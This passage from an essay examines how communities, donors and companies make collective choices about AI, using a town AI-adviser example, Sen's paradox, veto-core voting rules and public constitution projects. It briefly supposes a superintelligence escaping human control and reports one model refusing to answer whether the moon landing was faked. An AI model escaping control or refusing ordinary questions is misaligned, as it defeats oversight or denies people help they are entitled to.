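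The groups can also leave the decision to a law or a vote. If the ten towns voted and publishing required six votes in favour, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. A similar approach worked in 1974, when American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Laws help less when the groups are in different countries, because the most permissive country can allow what the others forbid, just as the most optimistic town can publish when the others would not.

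Deferring to others has a drawback when the lone actor is right. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues presumably opposed leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, so a vote among them would have prevented the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. Their answer seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether AI developers today are too bold or too timid.

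The same arithmetic supports the contributors' complaint about vetoes. If each of the 9,000 outsiders could block a good project, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly doing so, the project would have about a one-in-8,000 chance of surviving. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the others support.

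They also raise a problem about who should vote. Some people can't carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never prepared for it. If only people able to act may vote, the result will lean towards acting. Similarly, the town's residents who thought an AI adviser was a terrible idea kept their $20, so a vote of contributors on whether to extend it to the clinic would leave out many of its opponents.

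### When donors settle public questions

A town council might have held that vote among all 10,000 residents. Instead, a thousand people paid for something and the clinic accepted it. Several political theorists, including Theodore Lechterman in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), think private giving can settle public questions this way even when donors mean well.

In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich ask whether philanthropists should give the people they affect a voice. One of their examples, as Fung and Gray recount, is the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana. After the foundation gave about $100 million for treatment and care, deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation for drawing health workers away from primary care, since its AIDS work paid far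 more than usual. The patients who were left worse off had little chance to object.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich think donors should consult people even when a gift does no harm, because a donor who decides alone what is good for others treats them as less than equals. On this view, the contributors were wrong not to ask patients about alerts, even if the rule saves lives.

Outsiders may also have paid without knowing it. If the large givers can deduct their gifts from their taxes at a rate of 30%, the public gives up $246 of each $820 gift. That comes to $24,600, more than all 900 small givers paid together, so the contributors can hardly say that the money was only theirs.

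The best reply is that private giving lets people try things that a majority would never fund. Reich himself defended foundations in *Just Giving* (2018) partly because they can run long experiments that elected officials and companies have little reason to attempt. The town council might have rejected an AI adviser as too strange, and nobody would have learned whether it worked. That is a good reason to let the contributors offer one, but a much weaker reason to let them set the terms on which the only clinic treats people, because at that point the arrangement is a policy and no longer an experiment.

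### Is more participation the answer?

A community could give outsiders a say by inviting them into decisions about the adviser, but the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes this kind of wider participation in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that most uses of AI don't need the kind of justification that democracy provides, and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions. He also argues that it would take a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own, and that the public can overlook moral problems just as experts can. He doesn't think it is the right response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it, and would rather make government agencies more democratic.

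Much of this argument is persuasive in the town's case. The residents already elect a council, and if the council runs the clinic, it can decide whether the adviser is fit for use there and on what terms. A nurse with two jobs is more likely to vote every few years than to review alert thresholds in the evenings.

Bachmann and colleagues give some reason to disagree, noting that a few people make many of the important choices in developing AI, including choices about data and training that a council would never see. They also answer the worry about time by arguing that advocacy groups or regulators with technical knowledge can represent the public. Their position is fairly close to Himmelreich's, although they would also let the public decide how much weight each group's views get.

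Himmelreich's point about duplication is weakest for very powerful AI, because no elected body represents everyone such a system could affect. Even a democratic national agency answers only to its own country.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The best-known demand for outsiders' agreement concerns such an AI. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the early signatories. Tens of thousands of people later signed.

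The second condition is unusual because it would require public support even for a perfectly safe superintelligence, so the signatories are asking for legitimacy as well as safety. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity whether it was acceptable. OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed to agree in 2016 that people should be asked, when he told *The New Yorker* that the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that this never happened.

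The institute did poll people, but only Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since someone can want regulation and still want superintelligence soon. But the poll is decent evidence that the developers lacked strong public support.

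Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball argued that only a global organisation with almost unchecked power could enforce the ban. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball defended the more general view that democratic governments are meant to react to what the people want, not act ahead of them.

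Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce, which is true and a good reason to look closely at any specific plan for a ban. His general view about government is less convincing here, because voters can repeal a bad tax after it passes but might be unable to do anything if a superintelligence escaped human control.

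The signatories didn't say how much support would be enough, or whether people outside the country building the AI would count. If 70% of the world agreed, over two billion people would still face a risk they had refused. That is worse for them than requiring individual consent, but far better than letting a few companies decide.

One of thezvi's readers objected that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, ever met the statement's two conditions. A town that required strong public support for every new gadget would soon be back to the veto. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, saw this case as different because, he said, the developers themselves believe the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

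## Protecting individuals and minorities from a collective choice

Suppose the alert vote had no flaws. The contributors share a will, know how often the AI adviser raises false alarms, and all agreed beforehand to accept the result. The rule would still send a message about Miriam, a patient at the clinic, to her violent husband. Any protection she has must therefore hold even when the vote is sound.

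The town could protect people like Miriam with a fixed right that no vote can remove, such as a right to keep messages private. It could let each user choose her own settings within limits that apply to everyone. Or it could let a minority block a rule it finds intolerable.

### Fixed rights

A fixed right excludes some options from a vote. If users have a right to privacy, the contributors can still vote on the detector's sensitivity, but they can't vote to message Miriam's husband without her permission. This protects her even if she has no allies and doesn't know a vote is taking place.

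Whoever writes the list of rights may get it wrong, though, which is why Yudkowsky refused to build one into his design. A town can correct its mistakes more easily than a superintelligent AI's programmers can, for example by allowing amendments that four fifths of members support. Rights can also conflict, as the rights to privacy and emergency help do when a user describes an overdose and then stops replying, so the list needs a rule for which one takes priority.

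Even a very short list of rights can conflict with what everybody wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970.

### Sen's liberal paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with a common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Sen asked whether a group could respect such private choices and also follow the *Pareto principle*, which requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does.

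His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather make Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

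The contradiction takes four steps:

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".
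4. "Prude" therefore ranks above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude". Whatever the group picks, something else ranks above it.

The problem isn't limited to this book. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture on Sen's paper, goes through the three possible cases. If two people each have the final say over the same pair of options, they can contradict each other. If their pairs share one option, their preferences can form the cycle above. If all four options are different, a cycle can still form. Suppose the first person decides between *x* and *y* and the second between *z* and *w*. The first ranks the options *w, x, y, z* and the second ranks them *y, z, w, x*. Their decisions put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, which completes the cycle.

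Sen's result needs fewer assumptions than Arrow's theorem. It requires the group only to pick a best option, not to produce a full, consistent ranking, and it allows a third option to affect how the group ranks the other two.

### The same problem with AI settings

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that Prude's and Lewd's choices aren't independent, because there is only one copy of the book. The paradox would remain even if everyone had their own copy, or their own AI settings, as an invented example shows.

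Vera and Will are friends, and each controls whether the town's adviser may send alerts about their own messages. Vera doesn't want alerts for herself, but she worries more that Will would hide his worst days from an adviser that could report them. Will wants alerts but thinks Vera needs them more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Neither has alerts | Only Vera | Only Will | Both |
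| Will | Both | Only Vera | Only Will | Neither has alerts |

When each decides alone, Vera turns her alerts off and Will turns his on, but both would prefer hers on and his off. Their preferences form the same cycle as Prude's and Lewd's, even though Vera and Will have separate settings and neither is being spiteful.

### Ways out of the paradox

The group could compare only two options at a time instead of looking for a best one. Geist shows that this can lead to odd choices. For example, the group might pick "Prude" from all three options, although it would pick "nobody" if "Prude" were the only alternative. If the conditions apply to the whole list instead of to pairs, they rule out every option.

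Another response is to assume that people don't have such preferences, but Vera's and Will's are quite ordinary. The problem also arises for Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, which holds that a free person isn't subject to anyone else's arbitrary power. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that defenders of that idea can't easily use this kind of response.

The group could instead ignore "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private affairs. Geist objects that such preferences may come from real social concern. Prude, for example, may worry about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. A narrower approach is to protect a choice only when nobody else cares about the result. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a liberalism condition limited in this way is compatible with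 a form of the Pareto principle. But the limit would leave Vera unprotected, because her friend cares about her setting.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive their rights. Prude would be better off agreeing to read the book if that kept it away from Lewd. Similarly, Vera could offer to turn her alerts on if Will turned his off. This voluntary exchange would give both of them an outcome they prefer. But each would then be tempted to switch back, so somebody would have to check that both kept the agreement.

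For AI settings, the best response seems to be to let people waive their rights but not to enforce the Pareto principle when they don't. The organisers can tell Vera and Will that a swap is possible, but they shouldn't make it for them just because a survey found that both would like it. The drawback is that people will sometimes end up with an arrangement that none of them likes best.

### What the theorems mean for training AI

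Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour. Since no voting rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, Mishra argued that developers should disclose how they combine the ratings. Mishra concluded from Sen's theorem that a model trained democratically will always violate some users' private preferences, and that developers should therefore build narrower models for particular groups.

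The case for disclosure is good. The second conclusion goes too far, because Sen proved only that some sets of preferences produce a conflict. Narrower groups aren't a complete solution either, since Sen's proof needs only two people. One model can also treat two users differently, so their private preferences don't have to compete for a single response.

Researchers had already questioned how far Arrow's theorem applies. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) noted that the theorem depends partly on being unable to compare the strength of different people's preferences, a limit that may not apply to AI systems. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) described the large literature that followed Arrow, including methods that combine approvals, grades or judgements instead of rankings.

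*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's theorem "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for AI training. Unlike an election with a short list of candidates, a model has a vast range of possible outputs, and it changes as ratings come in. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), the options are the possible values of the model's internal parameters. One theorem shows that a single model can have the same average impact as picking a person at random and following that person's preferences. As in an election decided by one randomly drawn ballot, a minority would on average get influence in proportion to its size.

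Current methods don't generally work like that. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the standard method of reward learning ranks responses the same way as the Borda count, a points-based voting system. It also cites a result that, under general preferences, voting cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that a model trained on a single score can't serve diverse groups equitably, and proposes an alternative that aims to reflect groups in proportion to their size.

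Some of the damage is avoidable. An algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) produced rankings that went against unanimous or majority preferences less often than the usual linear method. But a model that follows majorities more faithfully may be worse for Miriam. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) warns that even strict Pareto efficiency can preserve an unfair situation, because it rules out helping a marginalised group if doing so would make the service slightly worse for the majority.

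Developers can also consider more than people's preferences. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that the impossibility theorem no longer applies in its strict form if outside considerations may also shape the result. A fixed right is one such consideration. Someone still has to choose which rights to fix, so the argument about whose values count moves from the ratings to the list of rights.

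### Personal settings within shared limits

Many disagreements about AI don't have to be settled in one side's favour. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about AI. Everyone seemed to want truthfulness, though people had different ideas of what makes something true. They openly disagreed about safety guardrails and about how human-like an AI should be. Combining these preferences into one model satisfies some users' preferences much better than others'.

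*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposed letting models learn from individual users' feedback within a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) built a technical version of shared limits. Their system first removes harmful ways of continuing a response, then looks for the most prosocial response among those that remain. If it instead weighed safety against other goals in a single score, a high enough empathy score could make up for a dangerous answer.

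Developers can personalise a model without asking users to set every option. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts with an established psychological questionnaire about a person's values. The system identifies which values are relevant to a question and adapts its answer to them, either with instructions alone or by also adjusting the model's internal activity or training. The study also measures whether the answers remain logical. In the town, a patient who values independence might get a list of treatments to consider, while one who values security might get a clear recommendation.

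Settings have drawbacks too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that a highly personalised assistant may slow its user's adaptation to changing social norms, because it keeps representing the user's old values. This result is theoretical and not based on observing real users, but settings can certainly go out of date. Miriam may have named her husband as her emergency contact ten years ago, when she trusted him. The adviser should privately ask her again from time to time.

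Letting people choose their settings also leaves open who decides which settings are available. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) raises this question and warns especially about providers that override users' choices. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely. The town, for instance, still has to agree on its defaults.

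It also has to decide whether the adviser may ever ignore a setting for the user's own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks, but does not answer, when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. If a competent adult has turned alerts off, believing she would be better off with one seems far too weak a reason to send it. That objection does not apply to a user who has stopped replying after an overdose, since she can no longer make a choice.

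### Giving minorities the power to block

Personal settings can't help when everyone needs the same rule, such as the order in which the adviser wakes the night nurse. The town could instead limit the majority by letting minorities rule out the options they find worst.

The economist Hervé Moulin developed the proportional veto core in the early 1980s to protect minorities from a collective choice. Roughly, a group with 30% of the votes can exclude up to 30% of the options. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), researchers have since applied it to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. The paper also describes a family of rules that can give more weight to majority power or to minority protection.

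*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) recommends Moulin's idea for the Habermas machine, an AI system that turns people's opinions into possible group statements. The machine has used a voting method that lets even a slight majority override everyone else. This method is poorly suited to finding common ground because the winning statement may be the one a large minority likes least.

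Dong and colleagues adapt the veto to consent. Each voter ranks the options and also marks which ones are acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, which may include all the options or none, for use in a later decision. This suits AI guardrails, where a community may want to permit many responses and forbid a few.

They give three reasons for withholding a society's consent to an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Each reason leads to a different test.

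Under an approval threshold, an option passes if at least a fixed share of voters, such as 50% or 90%, approve it. Dong and colleagues prove that, given some basic fairness conditions, this is the only kind of test whose result for each option doesn't depend on the others. But because a threshold counts only approvals, 400 people who slightly dislike a rule for different reasons have the same effect on the result as 400 who all consider it the worst thing on the ballot.

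**The Disapproval Veto Core.** A group of voters can block an option if none of them approves it and

share of options that they all prefer to it > 1 − (group's size ÷ number of voters).

Suppose there are ten voters and ten options. For a group of three, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so they can block an option only if all three prefer at least eight others to it. They can then block it even if the other seven voters approve it. A group of two would need to prefer all nine alternatives, and one voter alone couldn't block anything.

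One can think of each voter as holding an equal share of the power to remove options. With ten voters and ten options, each share is slightly less than is needed to remove one option. Three voters who agree can therefore remove the two options they like least, but not a third.

The obvious weakness of this test is that an option can pass with hardly any support. If most voters dislike it but disagree about what would be better, no group may be united enough to block it.

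**The Approval-Weighted Veto Core.** Here the blocking group's power depends on how many people approve the option. The group can block it if none of them approves it and

group's size ÷ number of approvers > 1 − share of options that they all prefer to it.

In the same example, the three opponents face seven approvers, and 3 ÷ 7 is about 0.43, so they now need to prefer six of the ten options instead of eight. If six voters disapprove and four approve, the six can always block the option, because 6 ÷ 4 is more than 1. An option that fewer than half the voters approve therefore never passes. Small groups get only slightly more power than before, since 5% of the voters can exclude about 5.3% of the options when everyone else approves an option.

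Doubling everyone's veto power would also ensure majority support, but an option could then go from blocked to permitted when another opponent of it joins the vote, because the people who were blocking it become a smaller share of the voters. The approval-weighted version avoids this.

Dong and colleagues deal with clearly better options by adding a final round of majority comparisons among the options that remain. If there is an option that every voter approves of, this round removes every option that any voter disapproves of. The combined method guards against all three problems.

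### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on five datasets. In the first, people had ranked four AI responses to each ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. The second consisted of computer-generated elections, and the third came from surveys about real political elections. The fourth used 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys to score imaginary patients. The fifth used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what self-driving cars should do in dilemmas, and treated 137 countries as voters.

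| Dataset | Number of votes | Majority threshold permitted an option that a minority could block under the Disapproval Veto Core | Disapproval Veto Core permitted an option that fewer than half approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Computer-generated | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

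The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had neither problem in any of the 1,048 votes, but its definition rules both out, so the useful finding is how often the simpler methods fail. In a typical political election, the least popular candidate permitted by the Disapproval Veto Core had the approval of only 4% of voters.

All three methods often permitted worse options alongside better ones. In 175 of the 319 votes on AI responses, voters unanimously accepted at least one response. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core still permitted a response that somebody had rejected in 132 of those 175 votes, compared with 150 for the majority threshold, 154 for the Disapproval Veto Core, and none for the combined method.

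The votes on AI responses are the most relevant to a town with an adviser, because people judged actual outputs. The kidney and Moral Machine votes depend on formulas that estimate what people would approve. In the political surveys, many people ranked only their favourites, so it is hard to tell which candidates they liked least. None of the datasets shows whether people would accept being blocked by a minority.

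### Who counts, and what is on the ballot

Dong and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied lists of voters and options, and that people answer honestly. Each assumption can change the result of the alert vote.

If the only options are compulsory alerts and no alerts, the 400 opponents prefer one of the two options (50%) to alerts. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, they would have to prefer more than 60% of the options to alerts, so they can't block the rule. Under the approval-weighted version they can, because 400 ÷ 600 is about 0.67, which is more than 0.5. If the 600 also find "no alerts" unacceptable, neither option gets consent. In practice the adviser would then stay silent, as the 400 wanted.

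A third option could let each user choose a contact in advance. If the 400 rank compulsory alerts last, they prefer two thirds of the options to compulsory alerts and can block them under either version. If the new option is the only one that all 1,000 contributors find acceptable, the combined method permits no other.

A dishonest organiser could reverse this by adding four harsher rules that nobody wants, such as alerts to employers. The 400 would then prefer only two of the seven options to compulsory alerts, and they couldn't block that rule under either version, even though their opinion of it hadn't changed.

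Who can vote matters just as much. The 400 are 40% of the contributors but only 4% of the town's 10,000 residents. If every resident voted and everyone else approved of compulsory alerts, the 400 would have little chance of blocking them.

The method also gives bad objections the same force as good ones. If 400 contributors despised the seasonal farm workers, they could use the same power to block a rule that gave the workers equal treatment in the nurse's queue. The workers have no vote, so they couldn't block anything themselves. A town that gives minorities a veto therefore still needs some fixed rights, partly to limit the veto.

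### Three versions of the alert rule

| Protection | Who could opt out | Who could block alerts for everyone | What it costs the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to privacy | Every user, who gets no alerts without agreeing to them | Nobody, though no vote can make alerts compulsory | The adviser can't alert anyone about a person who never agreed |
| A personal setting, with alerts on by default | Any user who finds the setting and changes it | Nobody | Some people who turn alerts off will later need one |
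| A minority veto | Nobody, if the rule passes | The 400, depending on the method and the ballot | If the 400 use the veto, even people who want alerts can't have them |

For alerts, the veto restricts other people more than any other protection does. It would let the 400 take the feature away from the 600, even though the 400 only need to keep it off their own accounts. The veto is better suited to the nurse's queue, where everyone must live with the same rule.

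With a right to privacy and a personal setting, the 600 could have alerts for themselves and the 400 would be left alone. The 600 would lose the power to protect people who never chose a contact, but the town could reduce that loss by asking every patient about alerts at the first visit.

Miriam isn't a contributor, so a veto for contributors doesn't protect her. Even if she had a vote, one person among 1,000 couldn't block a rule unless the ballot had about a thousand options. A setting that is on by default helps her only if she finds it before the adviser sends its first message. The right to privacy protects her from the start, but only if the clinic asks for her permission when her husband isn't in the room.

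## How communities have directed AI systems so far

In 2023 about a thousand Americans wrote and voted on rules for an AI model, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules they agreed on. This is probably the closest real equivalent of the town's alert vote, except that the voters hadn't paid for the model. AI companies have since consulted other communities, and a few communities own AI systems themselves. The cases are very different, but we can compare them by who paid, who decided, whether the decision bound the developer, and whether people could leave or refuse.

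### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Anthropic employees wrote the early version of Claude's constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write one instead.

For the study described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because participants in a pilot had submitted statements that made no sense. They thought this wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But they used a stricter test than having heard of it, asking whether people had recently read about generative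 AI and discussed it with friends or family.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Some removals were judgement calls. The project rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. A proposal to alert a user's relatives might well have been rejected too, since alerts depend on parts of the system outside the model.

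### Measuring agreement between groups

Polis doesn't simply count votes. It places people who vote alike near one another on a map and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which for two groups is

share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

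(Strictly, each share is an estimate of how likely a random member of the group is to agree.) A statement scores well only if both groups like it, as these invented examples show:

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |

The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed just over 85% support. This figure resulted from matching the length of Anthropic's constitution, not from a judgment about how much agreement was fair. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, because they weren't sure training would work with a constitution of a very different length.

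*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The process was much stricter than a simple majority vote, and it kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. It gave less protection to minorities too small to form a cluster. If five women in the sample had violent husbands and voted against alerts for that reason, their votes would have had almost no effect on the result for a group of hundreds.

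The groups mostly agreed with each other, but some statements didn't get enough support from both. Few people in either group wanted the AI to be "an ordained minister". Two opposing statements also failed: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

To turn the statements into training principles, the researchers merged similar ones and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that...". In its blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better and that it isn't sure it made the right choice.

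### What the public's model was like

The training resembled reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a grader model, not a person, compared pairs of responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle from the constitution. Those choices trained a second model to score responses, and its scores guided the main model's training.

Anthropic trained a "Public" model on the participants' constitution and a "Standard" model on the company's own constitution. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

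| Measure | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

A gap of 22 Elo points means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of comparisons, a difference Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. The clearest result was on a test of social stereotypes, where the Public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories, including disability, which the public's principles had emphasised. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

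The Public model's answers to opinion surveys were also 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, even though the public had designed it. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. Its constitution called for impartiality, and people may reasonably want an AI that doesn't share their politics.

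These results don't establish that participants got what they wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and the models were rated by paid raters recruited separately from the participants. Many of the training prompts may have had nothing to do with the public's principles, because Anthropic used the same prompts for both models, which it now thinks was probably a mistake. Participants also voted without discussing the principles with one another. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that the constitution expresses the will of the American public.

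Anthropic had not promised to use the constitution that 1,002 people had produced, and it used very little of it. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the project to Claude's constitution, which was that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This changed a product that many people used, but Anthropic chose which part of their constitution to keep.

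### OpenAI asks people to rank responses

OpenAI's collective alignment project, which it reported in August 2025, was more international. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, though everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices. Participants didn't write rules or read OpenAI's Model Spec.

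OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which may explain some of the agreement. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

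Where participants disagreed with the Spec, either a researcher or an AI model drafted changes to it. The researcher was slower but caught points that the AI's drafts left out. For example, the researcher saw that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to change rules with higher authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

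OpenAI had a decent reason for not simply adopting participants' preferences. Someone who likes a persuasive political answer in one conversation hasn't considered what happens if millions of people get answers tailored to their politics. But OpenAI didn't ask participants about this or show them the final proposals. It relied on its own interpretation of a thousand people's rankings, and it acknowledges that the way to find out what they thought would have been to ask them again.

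To learn more about people's reasons, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published a dataset from the same study with about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some criteria called for arguments on both sides and one called for a clear, one-sided stance. The full dataset includes both kinds. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

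The criteria were tested on new responses, with 982 people and 140 prompts. When the criteria favoured one of two responses, an individual participant preferred the same one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the whole crowd's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons. The match with the group was closer partly because averaging removes individual differences, including real disagreements that a company looking only at the average won't see.

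### What the companies did next

Both companies have continued to consult people without giving them a binding vote. According to OpenAI, anyone who works there can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version. Public feedback is only advisory, though it has led to many changes.

Anthropic didn't repeat the public vote when it replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the document describes the company's own vision for Claude. The document lists Anthropic employees, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as authors, and thanks outside reviewers. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes that the document doesn't settle who is in charge of amendments.

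Anthropic has since heard from many more people. Its *Societal Impacts* says that nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study, published in March 2026, of what they hope for and fear from AI. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. A company can learn a great deal from interviewing 81,000 people, but the 1,002 participants in 2023 produced a document that anyone could compare with what Anthropic adopted.

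A public constitution might also not cover every use of an AI system. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, discusses Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Claude's constitution played no part in the dispute because it doesn't govern military deployments. The limits Anthropic wanted were in a contract. So even if the public had written Claude's constitution, they would have had no say over one of Claude's most dangerous uses.

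### Systems that communities own

A company can ignore the people it consults because it owns the model. A few communities have avoided this problem by owning the data, the software or the organisation that runs it.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to record themselves reading phrases. About 2,500 people provided more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Te Hiku used the recordings to train its own speech recognition system, and public funding later helped it expand the work.

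Te Hiku restricts use of the recordings through a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires users to respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to Māori people. Speakers contributed their recordings individually, but Te Hiku decides on their behalf who else may use them. This division is sensible because a single speaker has little power to bargain with a technology company, and the language doesn't belong to any one speaker.

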